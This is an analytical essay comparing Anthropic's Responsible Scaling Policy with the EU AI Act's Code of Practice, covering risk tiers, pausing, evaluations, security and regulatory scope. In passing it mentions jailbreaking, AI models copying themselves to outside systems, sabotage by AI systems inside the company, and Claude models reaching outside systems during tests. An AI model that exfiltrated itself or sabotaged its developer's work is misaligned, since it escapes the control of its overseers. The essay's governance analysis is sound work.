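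METR's ten days of access, half the Code's example period, do not amount to a breach. The Code's figure covers adapting, running and analysing tests, whereas METR reported only how long it could use the models. METR also focused on AI research rather than all four named risks, and Anthropic works with other outside testers, including government institutes in Britain and the United States. But the Model Report must describe the access and resources that evaluators received, so the AI Office could ask why ten days were enough.

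The independence of these evaluations is harder to judge. METR worked unpaid, which removed one source of dependence. It drafted the summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final wording. This right to edit may conflict with the Code's requirement that evaluators be free from control, even if the evaluator accepts every change.

The Code's outside evaluators test a model, while the RSP's outside reviewers receive the private Risk Report and judge whether Anthropic's reasoning supports its conclusions. The reviewers also comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic must ask them to respond within 30 days of receiving the report, and it may restrict them only to protect confidential information. The Code does not require a public critique of this kind.

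However, Anthropic has to obtain such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect members of Anthropic's board, can also request a review, which may be private.

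Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold may have triggered the compulsory review. This is uncertain because the policy applies the test to individual models, whereas Anthropic based its determination partly on models it expected to build. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic has commissioned reviews anyway, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. For METR's November assessment of automated research, Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

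The Code requires an outside check after release, for which the RSP has no equivalent. Anthropic must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, including the model's written reasoning where available. It must also let some of them test the version with the fewest safeguards. In most circumstances it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

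### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Once Anthropic knows what the model can do, it must put in place safety mitigations that match those capabilities. They must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words requests to get around a model's restrictions. The Code suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or giving access to vetted users before everyone else, but does not require any one of these.

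For biological weapons, this duty largely duplicates the RSP. Anthropic has committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that automatically detect and block dangerous exchanges. It has also committed to testing these protections through red-teaming and by rewarding people who find weaknesses.

From May 2025 until April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin's account of the August 2026 Risk Report. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often inadequately. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so anyone looking for suspicious exchanges had to go back to the raw transcripts.

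Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. This offers some reassurance about the consequences, but a protection that Anthropic's own policy required was still missing for eleven months for a large group of people outside the company.

The RSP requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, and Anthropic published this one. Under the Code, if the classifiers were part of its Framework, Anthropic would have to record the departure in its next Framework assessment and plan how to prevent another. It would also have to update its Model Report if the gap materially undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. It would not necessarily have to tell the public, so fewer people might learn of a lapse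 than under the RSP, but they could include a regulator with the power to impose a fine. Under both sets of rules, the company can report a lapse only after discovering it.

The Code is more specific about theft, requiring Anthropic to set a Security Goal that states which attackers its measures will keep out. The goal must cover outside groups with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard already aims to protect against non-state attackers, so this requirement is probably not new to Anthropic.

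The goal must also cover insiders. The Code appears stricter on this point than the security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders. The Code's examples of insider threats include senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who have joined the company, and AI models that copy themselves to outside systems. Anthropic could not simply carry its old exclusion over into the Framework. It might still argue that the Code does not specify how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop. The listed measures include background checks, training in recognising insider threats, and isolated environments for models, and a company could adopt all of them without claiming that it can stop its most capable employees.

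The Code's minimum does not expressly include state-backed attackers, but Anthropic must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what its models can do or soon will be able to do. Anthropic's RSP recommends defending against state-backed attackers at the automated research threshold. In its Model Report, Anthropic must also explain how far its measures follow relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example. If Anthropic left state-backed attackers out of its documents under the Code, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask why, given the RSP's recommendation.

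Anthropic could reply that the Code lets it phase in security measures as capabilities grow. That would be a reasonable defence during an upgrade, but a poor one if its models already had the capabilities and the upgrade had no completion date.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Before the model goes on sale, Anthropic must compile its findings in a Model Report. Its core is a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which that justification would fail. Anthropic must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

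The supporting material must be detailed enough for officials to check the reasoning. For each relevant evaluation, Anthropic must supply the results, the method and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must also describe how it has used the model to develop other models and how it intends to develop this one further over the next six months.

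Anthropic already produces some of this material. It publishes a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, with each new model family. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must also specify how they intend a model to behave, which Anthropic already does in its published constitution for Claude. The forward plans, the samples and the delivery of the whole case to a regulator are new.

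Anthropic may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must supply an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. Officials might therefore receive the test results after customers have begun using the model.

New models will probably require Anthropic to report well before each six-monthly update is due. METR published its assessments of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. It must update a report sooner if its justification for accepting the risk weakens. If it deliberately changes a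 model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The Code differs most from the RSP in what Anthropic may redact. Anthropic may remove trade secrets, private information and dangerous details from its public Risk Reports, but it must disclose that it has done so. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions.

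METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions left outsiders unable to fully check METR's conclusions.

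*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary from November, describes a more specific discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. The two versions do not contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close Anthropic believed it was to an important level.

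The AI Office should learn more from the Model Report. The report must include information about material changes in the risk landscape, which would plausibly cover a large acceleration in research. Officials must keep the information confidential, so Anthropic has less reason to fear that disclosure would help its competitors. The Office will still see only what Anthropic puts in the report or provides on request, and it needs staff who can recognise a weak argument.

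The RSP requires more disclosure to the public and to employees than the Code does. The Code requires Anthropic to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and Anthropic can remove sensitive commercial information. The RSP requires a regular public report that covers all released models together and reviews earlier decisions. Anthropic must also share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

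Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. The August report described one, called Model 2, which the company had no plans to sell. The Code requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market, so a model used only internally does not need one.

In a Risk Report on a dangerous model, Anthropic also explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, whereas in a Model Report it has to explain why the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its Framework. Admitting in a Model Report that a safeguard has not been met therefore has more serious consequences for Anthropic.

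### Incidents and responsibility inside the company

The AI Act already requires Anthropic to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Each deadline is counted from the day Anthropic learns that its model was involved. Anthropic must report an incident if a connection to its model is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
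|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and Anthropic's response. Anthropic must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

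These deadlines go beyond the RSP, which has an internal channel for reporting breaches of the policy but no timetable for informing a regulator. An incident or near miss may also give Anthropic reason to update its Model Report or reassess its Framework, and it would then have to justify its safeguards again in light of what happened.

The Code also requires Anthropic to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. For example, a board committee or another independent body could oversee the work, and a senior executive who does not run research or products could monitor it. The people responsible need adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

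Anthropic already has a similar structure. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the RSP, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Reports. Staff can report breaches anonymously and are protected from retaliation. But the Code puts more weight than the RSP does on separating those who monitor risk from those who create it. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when it relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, an argument based on the dangers other companies' models already pose.

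The RSP is stronger than the Code on procedural checks because it commits Anthropic to an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, whereas the Code lets a company do its yearly Framework assessment itself. The outside review covers only the RSP's main procedural commitments, so it would not establish whether Anthropic had followed its Framework or whether a safeguard was good enough.

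### Outside comparisons of company policies with the Code

Independent groups began comparing company policies with the Code as soon as it appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched developers' practices to the Code's safety and security measures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared eight developers' policies with individual parts of the Code.

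The Future of Life Institute used a separate table for each subject. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) takes the Code's procedure for finding risks as its reference point, and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) takes the Code's duties on safeguards and cybersecurity. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers internal responsibility and the decision whether to proceed with a model.

All three tables use version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP. The governance comparison is the most outdated, because that version still contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew three months later. Any credit Anthropic earned there for its rules on whether to proceed does not apply to version 3.4.

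The tables also appeared a month before the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers a wider range of risks. Anthropic might therefore do better now than in 2025 on identifying risks and worse on holding back a dangerous model. A fair comparison today would measure the compliance framework against the Code and treat the RSP as a record of what Anthropic has chosen to do beyond it.

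## The rule that a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable

A single sentence in Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to Anthropic's old promise to pause. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute summarises this as a duty to base "go/no-go decisions" on that determination.

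The rule has no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. On its face, it is therefore stricter than anything left in Anthropic's RSP. But the signatory decides what risk is acceptable and whether a particular model qualifies, so the strength of the rule depends on how much freedom the signatory has in those decisions.

### How a company sets its own limit

The Code does not define acceptable risk, but Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to explain and justify in its Framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers by what a model can do, and it may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached, so a company whose model passes the top tier must add a higher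 one. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers do not suit.

The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the model's risks as a whole, and why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. CSET describes this step as comparing the company's risk estimates with criteria the company has set in advance. Reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. A company could set criteria under which a model at a certain tier is acceptable only if particular safeguards are in place, which is roughly how Anthropic's RSP worked until February 2026.

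In aviation, a regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, points out in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Papadatos wants future rules to set explicit limits for AI too, but concedes that this is still difficult for some risks because the practice of managing them is so new.

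When a signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get around or switch off. Suppose a company sets a tier at completing half of a set of expert tasks, and a new model completes 45%. If similar tests have understated earlier models' abilities by ten percentage points, an appropriate margin would require the company to treat the tier as reached. The Code does not prescribe the size of the margin, but the signatory must take into account how accurate such assessments have been in the past.

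A margin could matter in cases like Anthropic's February 2026 determination that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the RSP's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the threshold. When deciding under the Code whether a risk is acceptable, a company with doubts like these would have to build them into its margin, and might have to treat the model as having crossed the tier.

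### What a company must do when the risk is too high

If a signatory does not find the risks acceptable, it must bring them down to an acceptable level before it proceeds. Measure 4.2 lists three things it must do:

- keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- add safety or security measures;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The company repeats these steps until it can find the risks acceptable. The Code sets no time limit after which the company may proceed anyway, and it makes no exception for a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

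A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that it will soon be unable to find the risks acceptable. The forecasts in its Framework may show when it expected to reach that point.

A company may nonetheless be able to comply without pausing. The words "as necessary" let it restrict a model instead of withholding it, for example through licence terms or limits on use. If a model is dangerous only when anonymous users have access to it, restricting sales to vetted customers might make the risk acceptable. The company would lose some revenue but could keep developing the model.

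### The argument that the Code restores the pause

Measure 4.2 supports an argument that Anthropic is still committed to a pause in Europe, even though it removed the pause from its own policy. The argument holds only if the rule covers development as well as sale, and if acceptability depends on the model's own risk regardless of what competitors do. Someone outside Anthropic must also be able to review its judgement, because otherwise the commitment would be no firmer than the promise Anthropic removed.

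The Code's wording strongly suggests that the rule is meant to cover more than sales. Measure 4.2 names development alongside sale and use, and the glossary defines use to include a company's use of its own model. In the Model Report, the signatory must explain how it decided to proceed with each of these activities.

It is less clear when the rule would require a company to stop a training run. During training, the Code requires only the lighter tests at trigger points, unless the results show that more is needed. A company may therefore spend months training a model without deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

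Read literally, Measure 4.2 would forbid this, because the company would be proceeding without having found the risk acceptable. A more workable reading is that the company must stop once it finds the risk unacceptable or can foresee that it will. Even on that reading, "development" cannot include all further training, because some safeguards, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, are themselves training. A legal objection, which Papadatos accepts, is that the AI Act, and therefore the Code, does not cover models a company uses only internally.

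The judgement is easier to review than it was under the RSP, which gave regulators no right to a record of Anthropic's key decisions. Anthropic must justify its finding to the AI Office in the Model Report, including the safety margin it applied. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and be able to compile a record of its key decisions if the AI Office asks.

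The AI Office can review Anthropic's decision to release a model, but the Code does not require Anthropic to wait for that review or for approval.

Another difficulty is that Measure 4.2 lets a company proceed if it has *determined* that the risks are acceptable, so a company that made an honest mistake would appear to have complied. The determination must follow Measure 4.1, so one that ignored test results or omitted the safety margin would not count. But if a determination was defensible and still wrong, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act's general duty to mitigate risks.

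### The company's control over its own tiers

A stronger objection to the argument is that Anthropic writes the tiers, decides whether a model has reached them, and may rewrite them. A company that never wanted to stop could set its tiers so high that no model would reach them, or require only safeguards it already had. Papadatos welcomes the tiers because they oblige companies to choose their limits in advance rather than at release, but counts companies' freedom to define acceptable risk among the Code's weaknesses.

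The Code provides some protection against tiers that impose no real limit. The company must justify its tiers, and they must be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Framework must also be at least state of the art. The glossary places this above "best practice", meaning the methods that providers of such models accept as best, so Anthropic could not defend a weak tier merely by showing that its competitors had set theirs at the same level. Anthropic must also explain any change of tier to the AI Office in a changelog.

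The RSP also has a changelog, which gives some idea of what such a record can achieve. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

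These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met the revised threshold, so the changes did not put the threshold permanently out of reach. But the July revision excluded a situation that the earlier wording might have covered, and having to record the change did not prevent Anthropic from making it. Anthropic could also make such a change to its Framework first and answer the AI Office's questions later.

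The requirement that tiers be measurable may be a tighter constraint. Version 3.4 defines a doubled rate of progress as achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A company would double that rate by making an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

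Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without large contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. It must also consider it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Officials could check the arithmetic, but estimating the rate without AI takes judgement. They might reasonably doubt that the threshold is measurable enough to serve as a tier.

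Measure 4.2 also recreates an incentive that Williams and Freund found in the old RSP. If a company must stop when it finds a risk unacceptable, it has a reason to avoid that finding. Outside evaluators and the duty to justify the result make that finding harder to avoid, and an obviously empty Framework would be difficult to defend. But many Frameworks are defensible, and the company can choose one that lets it continue.

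### Whether a company can point to its competitors

The RSP's procedure for marginal risk analysis is similar to the collective action argument that led Anthropic to drop its promise. The procedure lets Anthropic argue that its own systems pose relatively lower risks, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

The procedure applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on a marginal argument, that its own models add little to that risk, to go ahead. Anthropic must then compare its models and protections with those of competitors in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report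 if the marginal argument plays a major role. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging a significant absolute risk from its own models even when it thinks their marginal contribution is limited.

Anthropic probably could not use the same argument to find a risk acceptable under the Code. The Code does not use the term "marginal risk". Measures 4.1 and 4.2 refer throughout to the risks "stemming from the model", and neither makes a risk's acceptability depend on what other companies are doing. They also do not mention weighing a model's benefits against its risks, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

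A defender of marginal analysis could reply that the phrase "stemming from the model" helps the company. If a terrorist group could get the same assistance from a competitor's model, arguably little of the danger stems from Claude. The European Commission's text describes weapons risks as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and a model cannot much lower a barrier that another model has already removed. The Code also suggests that a company study the capabilities of other models on the market when it gathers information about a risk.

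Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on the baseline used for comparison, which doesn't have to change when competitors release new models. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers work for which a team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few leading specialists, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Measured this way, Claude's contribution would look no smaller if a competitor released a dangerous model in 2026.

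The marginal reading would also be hard to reconcile with the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risks, which guides how signatories must read it. If every signatory could discount the dangers its competitors had already created, each might judge the risk from its own model acceptable and proceed while the total risk kept rising.

A company might instead argue that a risk is no longer systemic once many ordinary models pose it, and so could fall outside the rules. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. However, the Code requires signatories to treat the four named risks as systemic, so the argument would mainly help with other risks.

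The Code does allow one comparison with other companies' models. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Anthropic's best model would qualify only if someone published the weights of a more capable one. Because the Code limits this comparison to a single narrow exemption, it would be odd to infer a general permission where the text doesn't state one.

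Appendix 2, which governs the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, also involves comparing one model with another, but it offers even less support. To use the exception, Anthropic would need a good view of the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a company counts as having this for its own models. It counts as having it for another company's model only if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have that information about a competitor's closed model.

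Even with full access, Anthropic could not use a dangerous competitor as the reference, because Appendix 2 permits comparisons only with safe models. Marginal risk analysis, by contrast, is for when risk across the industry is already high. A model that qualifies under Appendix 2 still needs an acceptance determination. If the reference model later no longer counts as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

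Earlier drafts of the Code would be weak evidence either way, because companies signed only the final text. The European Commission (2025) published the third draft in March 2025 as the basis for a final round of changes.

Anthropic could still try to write a marginal test into its Framework, since tiers may include "other suitable metrics". It would have to justify how that test ensured that the model's risks were acceptable, which would be awkward if it had conceded in a Risk Report on the same model that the absolute risk was high. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject the justification, but would have to argue from the Code's wording and purpose, because no provision expressly rules out a marginal test.

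### When Anthropic still commits to delay

Appendix A of the RSP contains what remains of Anthropic's own commitments to hold back. They depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
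| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

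A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the automated research threshold. The two commitments to delay therefore do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make biological weapons. They also do not cover the situation Anthropic fears most, a close race in which at least one competitor has poor protections. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations has arisen.

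The old policy's escape clause was narrower because it applied only if a careless competitor was already at or near a threshold, in which case Anthropic would add only a small risk. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now prepared to reach a threshold first, when its contribution might not be small.

The RSP does not commit Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, but Measure 4.2 still applies. The Code could add most to Anthropic's own policy in this situation, provided the risk is unacceptable under Anthropic's Framework.

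### Whether the new policy conflicts with the Code

Nobody appears to have argued publicly that version 3.0 of the RSP conflicts with the Code, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have addressed the question. In their analysis of the rewrite, Williams and Freund mention the Code only to note that it gives practical content to the Act and that Risk Reports contain broadly the information companies are expected to provide under it.

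The rewrite of the RSP did not in itself put Anthropic in breach of the Code. The RSP is a voluntary policy that lets Anthropic proceed in cases where the Code forbids it, so Anthropic can comply with both by following the Code. It would break its commitment under the Code only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it had not found acceptable.

### One model under both documents

Suppose a new Claude model crosses the automated research threshold because it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic's security can stop well-organised criminals and the insiders its Framework covers, but not thieves backed by a leading state. At least one competitor is close behind with weaker protections, so neither of the RSP's commitments to delay applies.

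This security would meet the Code's minimum but not the RSP's industry-wide recommendation for this threshold, which is roughly level 4 on RAND's scale.

The promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was meant for a case like this. According to thezvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. However, in thezvi's reading, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not think being unable to prevent the theft of its weights is a reason for Anthropic to slow down, even beyond the old policy's higher threshold for automated research.

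Under the Code, whether Anthropic may proceed depends on how strict its Framework is. The Framework could require security against states before the risk at this tier counts as acceptable, or it could allow Anthropic to proceed with the security it already has.

| Stage | RSP 3.4 | The Code with a strict Framework | The Code with a lenient Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic may continue | Anthropic must make the risk acceptable before continuing | Anthropic may continue, with tests at its trigger points |
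| Internal use | Anthropic may continue, but must publish an analysis if the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed | Anthropic must not use the model until the risk is acceptable, if the Code reaches internal use | Anthropic may use the model and must keep assessing the risk |
| Release | Anthropic may release the model with a published risk analysis | Anthropic must withhold or restrict the model, improve security and assess it again | Anthropic may release the model after a full assessment, and must justify its finding to the AI Office |

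During training, the RSP requires Anthropic to continue its research into stronger security and its logging of AI development, but not to wait for the results. A strict Framework would require Anthropic to act as soon as it could foresee reaching the tier without the necessary security. If its Framework has a tier similar to the RSP's threshold, Anthropic could hardly claim after its November 2026 announcement that it had not foreseen reaching that tier.

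If Anthropic determines that the model, once in use inside the company, poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must cover the model if Anthropic is deploying it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In that report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the standard it recommends for the industry. Anthropic could therefore report that it falls short of that standard and still comply with the RSP.

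Under a strict Framework, the same admission would show that Anthropic was proceeding against its own criteria. Anthropic would also lose the most from a halt to internal use, since a model that can do the work of its entire research staff is valuable before anyone buys access to it.

At release, the Code's main remedies restrict sales. These restrictions would reduce misuse by customers but do little to prevent theft of the model's weights, which Anthropic stores whether or not customers in Europe can use the model. To reduce the risk of theft, Anthropic would have to improve its security, isolate or delete the weights, or not train such a model yet. Measure 4.2 is broad enough to require such steps, because it covers development and use, but the only restrictions it specifically lists are on making the model available.

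Anthropic might even argue that releasing the model adds almost nothing to the existing risk of theft. This is another marginal argument, with the company's own unreleased model as the baseline. It fails for much the same reason, since the test under Measure 4.2 is whether the risks from the model are acceptable, not how much the release would add to them.

Under a lenient Framework, Anthropic could proceed at every stage unless the AI Office challenged the Framework itself. If officials cited the RSP's recommendation on state-backed theft, Anthropic could point to its May 2025 explanation that the dangers of automated research generally involve sabotage by AI systems inside the company and do not depend on stolen weights. But that explanation concerned the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. For the much greater capabilities in this example, the current RSP explicitly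 includes theft among the dangers a developer should be able to rule out.

California could act more directly against a breach of a strict Framework if Anthropic had published the same rule in the framework it maintains under state law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a large developer there can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. California would have to prove only that Anthropic had broken its own rule, not that the missing security made the model unacceptably dangerous. The penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the prospect of such a case gives it another reason to avoid writing a strict rule.

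## Whether the rules reach training, testing and internal use

A pause in scaling would mostly mean that Anthropic stops training a more capable Claude, or stops using one for its own research, before any customer has access to it. Measure 4.2 of the Code covers development and use as well as sale, but if the AI Act does not apply to an unreleased model, Anthropic could depart from it during training without breaking the law.

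The Act's wording can be read either way on whether the rules cover training, testing and internal use, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. The Commission may soon have to take a position, because Claude models reached real outside systems during tests in 2026 and officials are now examining what happened.

### The exemptions for research and development

Under Article 2(1), the rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. On its face, this covers everything Anthropic does to a new Claude model before its release, including early experiments, the main training run and safety tests. In the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds it unclear whether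 the exemption covers all of these stages or only some. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary trials of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data and check that the system complies. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by describing a trial on the public as research.

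The exemption in Article 2(6) continues after a model is in use. It applies to models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A Claude model that Anthropic also intends to sell has another purpose, so it would not qualify. It is harder to say whether a model that Anthropic builds only to automate its own AI research would qualify.

Pistillo argues that the exemption would not cover such a model if the research was aimed at products, because recital 25 distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a deliberately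 flawed model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while improving the training methods for the next commercial model would be product-oriented research.

The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Pistillo acknowledges that some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that the broad meaning of scientific research in EU data protection law includes privately funded work. General findings also often end up in products. Even so, Anthropic would struggle to show that a model it used for everyday research on more capable successors had only a scientific purpose.

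### Texts that reach back before release

The best argument for covering unreleased models is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Article 52(1)'s duty to notify the Commission can also apply while a model is still in training. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total computation before it starts the main training run, and notify at that point if the estimate is high enough. Because the Code's deadline for confirming the Framework runs from this notification, Anthropic may need its risk tiers ready near the start of training.

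Under recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 applies the same idea to cybersecurity. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds a model's general abilities, not with any smaller experiments before it. The lifecycle includes all later development of that model by the provider, before or after it goes on the market. The Commission concludes that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from the start of that run, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The Code's signatories accept a similar principle, which expressly includes development before a model goes on the market.

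These texts differ in legal weight.

| Text | Status | Effect on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) | Binding law | Exempt scientific research models, and research, testing and development before release |
| Articles 52(1) and 55(1) | Binding law | Require notice of a model that will pass the threshold, and cover risks from development |
| Recitals 25, 97, 114 and 115 | Part of the Act, but only an aid to interpreting its articles | Mixed: some limit the duties before release, others refer to the whole lifecycle |
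| The Commission's guidelines | Not binding, but the basis for its enforcement | Start the duties at the main training run |
| The Code | Voluntary | Covers development and internal use |

A court would start from the articles. The Court of Justice has held, in a series of judgments that Pistillo cites, that a recital cannot override an article. The reference to the entire lifecycle in recital 114 therefore cannot override Article 2(8) on its own, and the guidelines carry even less weight than a recital.

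One way to reconcile the articles is to treat Article 2(8) as postponing the duties. According to recital 25, the exemption does not affect the obligation to comply once a system that results from the research goes on the market or into service. On this reading, poor risk management during training would become a breach only when Anthropic released the model. Officials could not act against Anthropic during training, but at release it would have to show that it had managed the risks throughout development.

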